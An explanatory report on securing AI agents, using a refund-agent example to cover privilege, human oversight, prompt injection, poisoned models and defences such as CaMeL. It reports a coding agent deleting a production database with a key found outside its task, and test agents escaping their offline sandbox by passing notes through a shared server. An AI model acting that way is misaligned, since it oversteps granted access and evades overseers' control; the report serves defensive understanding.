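# Securing the infrastructure that AI agents run on: the risks, the emerging standards and the evidence that they help

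## What an AI agent is and what it runs on

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools. The model only turns text into more text, but the software around it lets that text set off a search, a file change, an email or a payment. AI infrastructure is everything a model or agent runs on and acts through: the computers, the model, the programs that connect it to other systems, the passwords and keys, the data and the logs. Securing it is largely ordinary computer security, but a statistical model picks the next action, and often nobody checks that action before it happens.

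In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to the guidance, agents differ from earlier language-model systems because they work on loosely specified objectives, act without continuous human intervention and make long-term plans. Some also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

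Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads incoming tickets, looks up the orders they concern and issues refunds. The job is repetitive, so a shop would want to automate it, but the agent handles personal data, reads text written by strangers and can move money.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works from the inside. The refund agent would follow the same cycle:

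1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. This contains the shop's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's ticket, in which she writes that her parcel never arrived.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates text, a step that engineers call inference. The text is either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as "look up this order".
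3. The harness executes the tool call and appends the result to the prompt. In this case the result shows that the courier never recorded a delivery.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and generates again, perhaps a request to refund £40. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply to the customer instead of another tool call.

The model requests a refund by generating text, and the harness and the systems behind it determine whether any money moves. A limit written into the harness therefore holds whatever the model generates, even if the model ignores the same limit in its prompt.

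Codex has both kinds. Its harness adds a message to the prompt describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. Separately, a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks an agent's code can reach) applies to the commands the agent runs on the user's machine. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. If the shop bought its refund tool from a supplier and connected it this way, a sandbox like the one in Codex would not constrain it.

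The shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the courier's data all end up in the same prompt. Codex labels the messages with roles that rank them by priority, from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". The labels guide the model, but they do not physically separate instructions from information. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

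The prompt also keeps growing, because each request carries the whole history of the conversation and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle at once. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a risk that such compression can lose important constraints, so operators may need to repeat critical instructions. For example, if a manager tells the refund agent halfway through a long session to stop refunding a certain product, that instruction may be lost.

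The same prompt also does not always lead to the same action. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that randomness in how models generate text and small differences in context make an agent's behaviour hard to reproduce. A shop that sees an agent handle a difficult ticket correctly once has therefore learned little about how it will handle similar tickets later.

Larger systems run several loops at once. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a coordinating agent passes subtasks to specialised agents that share a short-term memory. The shop might have one agent to sort tickets, another to look up orders and a third to pay refunds. Each would then read text that another agent produced.

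### The layers of infrastructure

An intruder can attack the refund agent at several depths, and the prize differs at each.

| Layer | What it is | What an intruder gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing cluster and model weights | The machines that run the model, and the numbers learned in training that make up the model | A copy of the model that runs without its owner's safeguards |
| Serving software | Programs that receive prompts, run the model and return its output | A view of the prompts passing through, and a chance to alter the replies |
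| Harness | Code that builds prompts, executes tool calls and enforces limits | Control over which tool calls go through and which limits apply |
| Tools and connectors | The order lookup, the refund function, the link to the courier | A channel for feeding false results or planted instructions to the model |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens that let the agent into the order and payment systems | The agent's access, without any need for the agent |
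| Data and memory | Tickets, order records, notes kept from earlier cases | Customers' personal details, and a place to plant text that affects later cases |
| Logs | Records of prompts, tool calls and results | A way to hide what happened, plus any secrets that the logs contain |

Most companies that use agents control only part of this stack. They rent the model from a company such as OpenAI and reach it over the internet, so the cluster, the weights and the serving software belong to someone else. Even a single prompt is split between the two sides. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server sets the system message, while the customer's software supplies the tool list and the other instructions. The customer's security work therefore starts at the harness. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines must also secure the cluster, the weights and the serving software.

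Credentials deserve particular attention because anyone who holds the refund agent's key can call the payment system directly, bypassing the model and every instruction in its prompt. The logs will then record the theft under the agent's name, which delays detection. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that organisations make it easier for thieves when they leave keys unchanged for long periods or share one key among several agents. The NCSC counts an agent's keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of its "blast radius", the security term for everything that a failure or break-in could reach.

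A model selects a tool partly from a written description of what the tool does, and the agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A malicious supplier might therefore get models to choose its tool by writing a persuasive description, without breaking into any system.

*The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from UK regulators' Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), includes one more layer, the interface through which people set goals and supervise. In the shop, this might be the screen where a clerk approves large refunds, and an intruder who gets into the clerk's account can approve them too.

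### Human in, on and out of the loop

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or watching each step. The NCSC distinguishes three settings in interim advice that it published on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI systems. Formal guidance will eventually replace the advice, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner gives the definitions:

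- **Human in the loop:** people approve actions before they occur. The refund agent prepares a £40 refund and waits for a clerk to click.
- **Human on the loop:** people monitor activity and can intervene. The agent pays refunds as it goes, while a supervisor watches a live list and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the agent operates without human review. It pays refunds through the night, and nobody examines them.

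The middle setting, "on the loop", gives less control than it may seem to, because a supervisor can intervene only in what she notices in time, and agents can work faster than people can follow. If the payment leaves the shop's account within a second, she finds out afterwards unless the shop builds in a delay.

A shop can set different levels of human oversight for different actions. It could let the agent look up orders unsupervised, have a supervisor monitor small refunds and step in if needed, and require a person to approve large ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would have serious consequences. They also say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The NCSC advises organisations to ask first how much autonomy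 the job needs.

Lazer and colleagues use a different scale with five levels, from a model that gives a single response to a single request (level 0) to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously (level 4). It combines what a system can do with how closely people oversee it. This scale helps in comparing products, but the NCSC's settings are more useful to the shop's owner, who has already chosen a product and needs to know where to put the clerk.

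### Privilege, security and governance

An agent's autonomy is different from its privilege, which is what its accounts and credentials allow it to read, change or trigger. An agent that answers delivery questions overnight without supervision has a lot of autonomy but very little privilege. If an agent has full access to a payment system but a clerk must approve every action, it has a lot of privilege and very little autonomy.

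Computer security traditionally protects three properties of a system. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, and it fails if the refund agent shows one customer another's address. Integrity means nobody changes data or triggers actions without authority, and it fails if the agent sends a refund to a stranger's card. Availability means the system works when people need it. Attackers can undermine availability with a sponge attack, which feeds an agent inputs that exhaust its computing budget.

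Least privilege limits the damage to all of these. It means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the refund agent, the shop's systems would issue a new credential when a ticket opens. It would cover only that customer's orders, permit one refund no larger than the price paid, and expire when the ticket closes. This takes longer to set up than creating one account that can read every order and refund any amount, and leaving its key with the agent permanently.

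The guidance from ASD's ACSC describes a similar hypothetical case. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and fetch account details. It adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing that component's access, and it grants broad permissions once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on the stored permissions, the attacker can reach account functions that should require a new check for each request, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Even without a better model, checking every request would have kept the attacker out of the account functions, and separating the agents more firmly would have made it harder to reach the billing and refund agents.

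All of this is part of security, which prevents harmful access and action. Governance covers who decides what the agent may do, who answers for the result and what the organisation records. For example, a manager's decision to set a refund limit of £100 and put her name to it is governance, while the software check that rejects a request for £101 is security. A company can have one without the other, such as a policy that no software enforces or an enforced limit that nobody remembers setting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants teams to establish who owns an agentic system before they deploy it.

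Security teams and management both need records of what agents did. If three agents together approve a wrong payment and each keeps its own partial log, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused the error. The security team then cannot fix the fault, and management cannot say who was responsible.

### How widely organisations use agents

Large companies have moved well beyond trials of AI agents, though the figures depend on what is measured. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 online responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. No more than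 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function, so a company that counts as "scaling" may well be doing so in only a few departments. IBM asked about production use instead, and 35% of the more than 3,200 senior executives it surveyed in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East said they were running agentic AI in production, IT-Online reported.

Agents like the refund agent are no longer unusual. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published on 3 December, reports a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Of these, 60% reported using agents for customer-facing tasks and 21% reported letting them initiate financial transactions. These are executives' accounts of their own organisations, collected by firms that sell AI services, so they are better evidence of the direction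 of adoption than of its exact level. Even so, 21% is a striking share, given that ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

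## Why more autonomy raises the stakes

A company that lets an agent start payments on its own is betting that the agent's mistakes will be rare, small or easy to reverse. The argument that this bet gets worse as agents become more autonomous runs as follows:

1. An agent working alone takes more actions per hour than a person, and nobody reviews most of them.
2. It acts with real authority, through accounts that can move money or delete data.
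3. Nobody can undo some of those actions.
4. The chance of a mistake per action does not fall fast enough to offset the larger number of actions.
5. The expected loss therefore rises.

Expected loss is an average, calculated by multiplying the number of actions by the chance that each goes wrong and the cost when it does. If the refund agent pays 1,000 refunds of £40 and 0.1% go to the wrong person, the shop should expect to lose £40, which it can afford. Suppose the same agent could also delete the order database, at a cost of £100,000. Even a one in 100,000 chance of deletion per action would add £1,000 to the expected loss over those 1,000 actions.

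Few people dispute that agents are fast and hold real authority, but the claim about their error rates is harder to settle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that agents work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes people giving agents their own passwords, and companies giving them long-lived keys that allow far more access than the job requires.

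### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose every step an agent takes has the same independent chance *p* of doing harm. The chance of getting through *n* steps without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. The longer runs are realistic, since one job can involve hundreds of tool calls.

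| Chance of harm per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that takes ten times as many steps needs an error rate about ten times lower to keep the risk where it was.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to success: an agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. Alenezi calls this an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Cascades do lower the success rate. If the refund agent pulls up the wrong customer at step three, every later step is more likely to go wrong. But correlation alone can raise the success rate by concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps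 each, with *p* at 0.1%, there will be about 100 harmful actions in total. If they fall at random, about 63 of the runs contain at least one. If they come in clumps of ten, only about ten runs contain any, but each of those contains about ten. The average loss is the same, but a small shop that might survive scattered errors might not survive ten in one run.

METR's data suggest that failures do cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the rest. If the refund agent mishandles a certain kind of ticket, it may well mishandle every ticket of that kind.

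The formula also assumes that harm is accidental. An attacker who finds ticket text that fools the agent will send it again, so *p* is no longer a fixed rate.

### How long a fault runs

When an agent misreads a rule, every action that depends on the rule is wrong until somebody stops it. A simpler calculation fits this case:

wrong actions = actions per minute × minutes until detection

Suppose the refund agent misreads the returns policy at the start of an eight-hour night and pays ten refunds a minute, averaging £40 each. By morning it has paid 4,800 wrong refunds, worth £192,000. A night clerk who made the same mistake but paid one refund every four minutes would have lost the shop £4,800. But if an alarm stops the agent after five minutes, it has paid only 50 wrong refunds, worth £2,000, which is less than the clerk would have lost overnight.

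Most of the damage from an agent's speed happens when detection is slow, and fast action and slow detection tend to occur together. Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that the NCSC has warned of this problem.

Quick detection also helps only when losses build up gradually. If a single action does all the damage, an alarm five minutes later is of little use.

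### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for rental businesses, mostly car hire firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, it lost its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He describes a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

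The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found a key for this in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. In nine seconds, one request deleted the production volume and, as far as Crane could tell, its backups.

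PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms it served had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. The two sides, which both have reputations to protect, disagree about the key. Crane says that Railway gave customers no way to restrict what a key could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. They agree that the key could do far more than manage domains, and the agent's request would have failed with a narrower one.

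The case also shows that whether an action can be reversed can depend on the interface used. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that a customer could change her mind. The programming interface that the agent used carried out deletions immediately, and the customer could not undo them herself. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

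The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, but this did not stop the request. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, but it does suggest that the rules were in the prompt. DIGIT reported that the NCSC, in its August 2026 advice, warned organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

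A single case cannot show how often this happens. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to exposed data, disruption or financial loss. That figure is a share of companies, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many actions the agents took.

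### Better models and longer tasks

Crane expected readers to say he should have used a better model, and he answered that he was already using the best one on sale. The objection is still a good one in general. If the error rate falls tenfold while jobs get ten times longer, the risk per job stays about the same, and if the error rate falls by more than that, the risk goes down.

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure,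 put the horizon of frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

Those figures imply that models are quickly getting more reliable. On the simplest assumption, that an agent is equally likely to fail at each minute's worth of human work, doubling the horizon halves that likelihood. But if users also double the length of the jobs they give agents, each job is as likely to fail as before. Premise 4 therefore depends on how people respond to better models as well as on the models themselves.

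A 50% success rate is also far below the reliability that a payment system needs. Under the same simple model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes. This figure is rough because METR fits a different curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

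People often misread the measure in other ways:

- The horizon describes how hard a task is, and not how long an agent can safely work alone.
- METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Agents do worse on messier work.
- METR compares agents with capable people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well would usually be faster.
- METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.
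- Failing a test task usually means not finishing it, which is different from doing damage. The horizon does not supply the *p* in the formula above.

Statisticians have found further problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by a pseudonymous analyst, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could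 shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents may perform worse at work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is disputing forecasts of imminent super-intelligence, but his evidence also matters for security. If he is right, companies that use benchmark scores to decide how much to delegate are delegating too much.

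METR itself has moved towards messier tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes open-ended tasks such as designing new evaluations for AI models, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Weak judgment may matter more for safety than weak coding. At PocketOS, the agent found a key and wrote a valid request, but wrongly decided that deletion was an acceptable way to fix a login problem.

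Greater skill can add to the danger. An agent that gave up at the credential mismatch would have done no harm. NIST warns that even tightly restricted agents may exploit weaknesses or pick up forgotten credentials to extend their access. In the summer of 2026, models being tested at several AI companies got into outside systems, mostly by basic methods like these.

### Autonomy without access, and access without autonomy

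Autonomy mainly raises the number of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, and privilege raises the damage each of those actions can do. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on the combination of the two.

A shop could leave an agent running unsupervised for a week with no passwords or network connection, only a folder of product reviews to summarise. Even if the agent took 100,000 steps and got thousands of them wrong, the shop would lose only some computing time and end up with poor summaries. Someone might order the wrong stock after reading them, but the agent could not place the order itself.

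The hard part is ensuring that an agent really has no access. Nobody at PocketOS meant to give the agent access to the production database, but the agent could read a file containing a key that could be used to delete the database. NIST points out that an agent running under a developer's own account acts with that developer's permissions, whatever its task. An agent's privileges therefore include those of every credential it can find, and an owner who considers only the access she meant to grant will underestimate them.

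Another agent might have administrator rights over all the shop's systems but take only twenty actions a day, with a person approving every command. A single careless approval could still wipe out the business, and a thief who copied the administrator key would not need approval at all. Most shop owners should worry more about this agent than about the one summarising reviews.

The danger of giving an agent more autonomy therefore grows roughly in proportion to the privileges that come with it. A shop that lets its agent work through the night, but also cuts the agent's refund limit and removes its access to old orders, may face less risk than before. Earlier in 2026, the NCSC advised organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That advice applies to supervised agents as well.

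### Asking a person to approve each step

Human approval keeps the agent's speed at preparing work and leaves the decision with a person, but it works only while that person is attentive. Suppose an agent makes harmful requests in 0.1% of its steps, which gives a 63% chance of harm over 1,000 steps. A reviewer who catches 90% of those requests cuts the error rate to 0.01% and the chance of harm to about 10%. If she is tired and catches only 20%, the chance of harm is still 55%, and the shop gains very little from paying for a reviewer.

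NIST expects people to tire of reviewing agents' requests if agents ask too often. It calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an established attack on logins. Many systems ask users to confirm a login by tapping a notification on their phone, so an attacker who has stolen a password can send notifications until the user approves one to make them stop. Users whose agents keep asking for permission similarly learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The record then shows that a person authorised each action, although nobody really considered it.

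Reviewers also need information that the request may not contain. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it held live customer data. A diligent reviewer could easily have approved the request, thinking it was part of a test.

Tools that let an agent ask its user questions during a task can help it stay on course, but NIST warns that an agent may use them to request passwords, which would let it impersonate the user.

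The answer is to ask for approval less often and for more important actions, as the shop does if it asks the clerk only about large refunds. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions in advance. Both approaches make it more important for the shop to set the limits well, because nobody will review the individual actions within them.

### Agents in attack and defence

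Defenders can also use agents to find weaknesses before attackers do and to detect attacks sooner. The UK plans to build a national system that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. If defence improves as fast as attack, more autonomy need not raise the stakes overall.

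The NCSC doubts that it will, at least for now. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the NCSC published in September 2026. An attacker mostly faces technical problems and does not care if his agent breaks something in the target's network. A defender's agent works on systems that the business needs, so a mistake by the agent could cause an outage. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes him calling this "an inconvenient truth". He advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk actions first, often those where the agent only advises a person. He also wants research into how to prove that an action is safe. For example, AI could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect.

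Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of several vendors quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, objects that attackers are not so free. A careless agent can leave evidence or hit the wrong target, and its operator could go to prison. The figures at the time gave him some support. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

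Two months later the NCSC reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had knocked services offline or breached systems, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers were using agent frameworks such as ARTEX, which developers built so companies could test their own defences. The security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, Infosecurity Magazine reported, though the count may include legitimate testers. Fear of arrest has evidently not deterred enough attackers to prevent a rise.

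The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, attributes the frameworks' attacks to known kinds of weakness, such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. Agents made it easy to try these weaknesses quickly and persistently against many organisations. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence eventually, but says that AI defence programmes need time to mature, and its eight-point plan relies mostly on older methods. Limiting how many requests an account can make reduces how many actions an attacker can take per minute. Honeytokens, which are fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, help defenders detect attackers sooner.

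## Hijacked agents and agents that act without instruction

An agent can harm its operator because an outsider has taken control of it, or because it takes a step that nobody asked for. If the refund agent sends £500 to a stranger, the shop loses £500 whether a fraudster planted an instruction in a ticket or the agent misjudged an honest ticket. But the two faults need different repairs, and US agencies now classify them differently.

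### Why planted text works

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written software ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands separately from customers' data, so that the database never executes what a customer types. The NCSC compared the two problems in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and warned that language models may never have an equivalent fix. Role labels in a prompt don't provide this separation because they are part of the same text, and training only makes the model more likely to prioritise the shop's messages.

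The job itself adds to the difficulty, because the refund agent is there to deal with customers' requests and can't disregard them all. "Please pay it to my new card" may be reasonable, and so may "your colleague already approved this", if a colleague did. A rule such as "ignore instructions in tickets" is therefore unclear, and the model has to guess from the wording which sentences are requests to consider and which are attempts to take over.

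### The refund agent as a confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected folder that contained the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save some output to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

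The refund agent can fail in the same way. A fraudster with no access to the shop's payment system opens a ticket about a cheap order and adds a paragraph that looks like a manager's approval for a much larger refund. The model generates a request for that amount, the harness sends it with the agent's key, and the payment system accepts the key and pays. The fraudster doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server, because the payment system checks that the request came from the agent but not whose instructions the agent was following.

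This is why hijacking an agent is worse than hijacking a chatbot. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, said in comments on federal use of agents that attacks which used to produce manipulated outputs now produce manipulated actions. A chatbot that reads the fraudster's ticket might write a bad reply, while an agent might carry out the instructions in the ticket. But if the shop gives the agent a credential that covers only the customer's own order, the fraudster can at most get his own money back.

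### Poisoned tools, packages and models

Attackers can also reach the agent through products that the shop installs.

A poisoned tool is another route for prompt injection, because it returns text that contains planted instructions. It may be more dangerous than a ticket, because a shop has much less reason to distrust its own courier's data than a stranger's complaint.

A poisoned software package can do harm without manipulating the model, because it is ordinary malicious code that runs with whatever access the harness has. Familiar names help such packages spread. According to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, a repository that impersonated OpenAI became popular on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, before anyone found the malware in it. Researchers who came across it reasonably assumed that OpenAI was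 behind it.

A poisoned model is the hardest to detect. Its maker, or someone who tampers with its training data, can make it behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted such a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the larger models trained on far more text. This undermines the assumption that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poison. The experiment doesn't prove that an attacker could make a leading model steal money, because the trigger only made the models produce gibberish and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

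### How often attacks succeed

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, demonstrated this in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles email, banking, travel and chat while attackers plant text in its data. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes agents on sale now, but the gap between them still shows how much the tester's effort matters.

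The centre also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 80% rate implies that some attacks nearly always fail and others nearly always work eventually, the same clustering that METR found in agents' ordinary failures. The shop can therefore learn little about whether a new trick will work from seeing another one fail a hundred times.

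Published defences have turned out weaker than their designers reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The defences included extra warnings in the prompt, special training and filters that look for suspicious text. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A supplier's claim to block 99% of attacks is therefore weak evidence unless somebody who knew how the product worked tried to beat it.

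### Separating control from data

A more promising approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limits what they gain by it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system of this type, called CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates control flow, meaning which steps happen and in what order, from data flow, meaning the values that pass between the steps. With the refund agent it would work as follows:

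1. One model sees the shop's instructions but never the ticket. It writes a short program: get the order number from the ticket, look up the order, check the courier's record, refund the price paid.
2. A separate model reads the ticket and returns the order number. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it call one.
3. Conventional software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
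4. Before each tool call, that software applies the shop's rules. One rule might allow refunds only to the card in the order record, and never to a card number that came from a ticket.

The last step is necessary because a fixed program can still use a corrupted value. Without the rule, planted text might change where the refund goes, even though it can't add a second refund to the program.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run because AI companies charge by the amount of text processed.

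CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what the agent reads. A customer who lies about a missing parcel can still fool the agent, just as she might fool a clerk. People must also write the rules and keep them up to date. The design suits jobs with predictable steps, such as refunds, much better than jobs like programming, where an agent often has to read an error message before choosing its next step. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the 12 defences they attacked. However, most of those defences failed because the model didn't spot the attack, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model doing so.

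### What counts as a control incident

None of these defences helps if the agent goes wrong without an attacker. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling such cases during training and testing. The document uses "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. A summary in the National Law Review gives its new definitions:

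- **SI control incident:** one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unwritten policies count too, provided their purpose is to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.
- **SI control near-miss:** an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
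- **Uninstructed:** neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action.

A hijacked agent therefore doesn't cause a control incident, because the attacker's planted text counts as an instruction. The agencies also exclude agents whose models were deliberately backdoored. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a system, while in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. In earlier workshop slides, NIST similarly distinguished AI as the object of an incident from AI as its subject. It may now split its main incident-response guide on that basis, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

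The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are written mostly for AI developers. CISA says they are aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Agents of this kind caused the best-known incidents of 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's account. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had left off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet.

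According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get internet access through the package server and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed.

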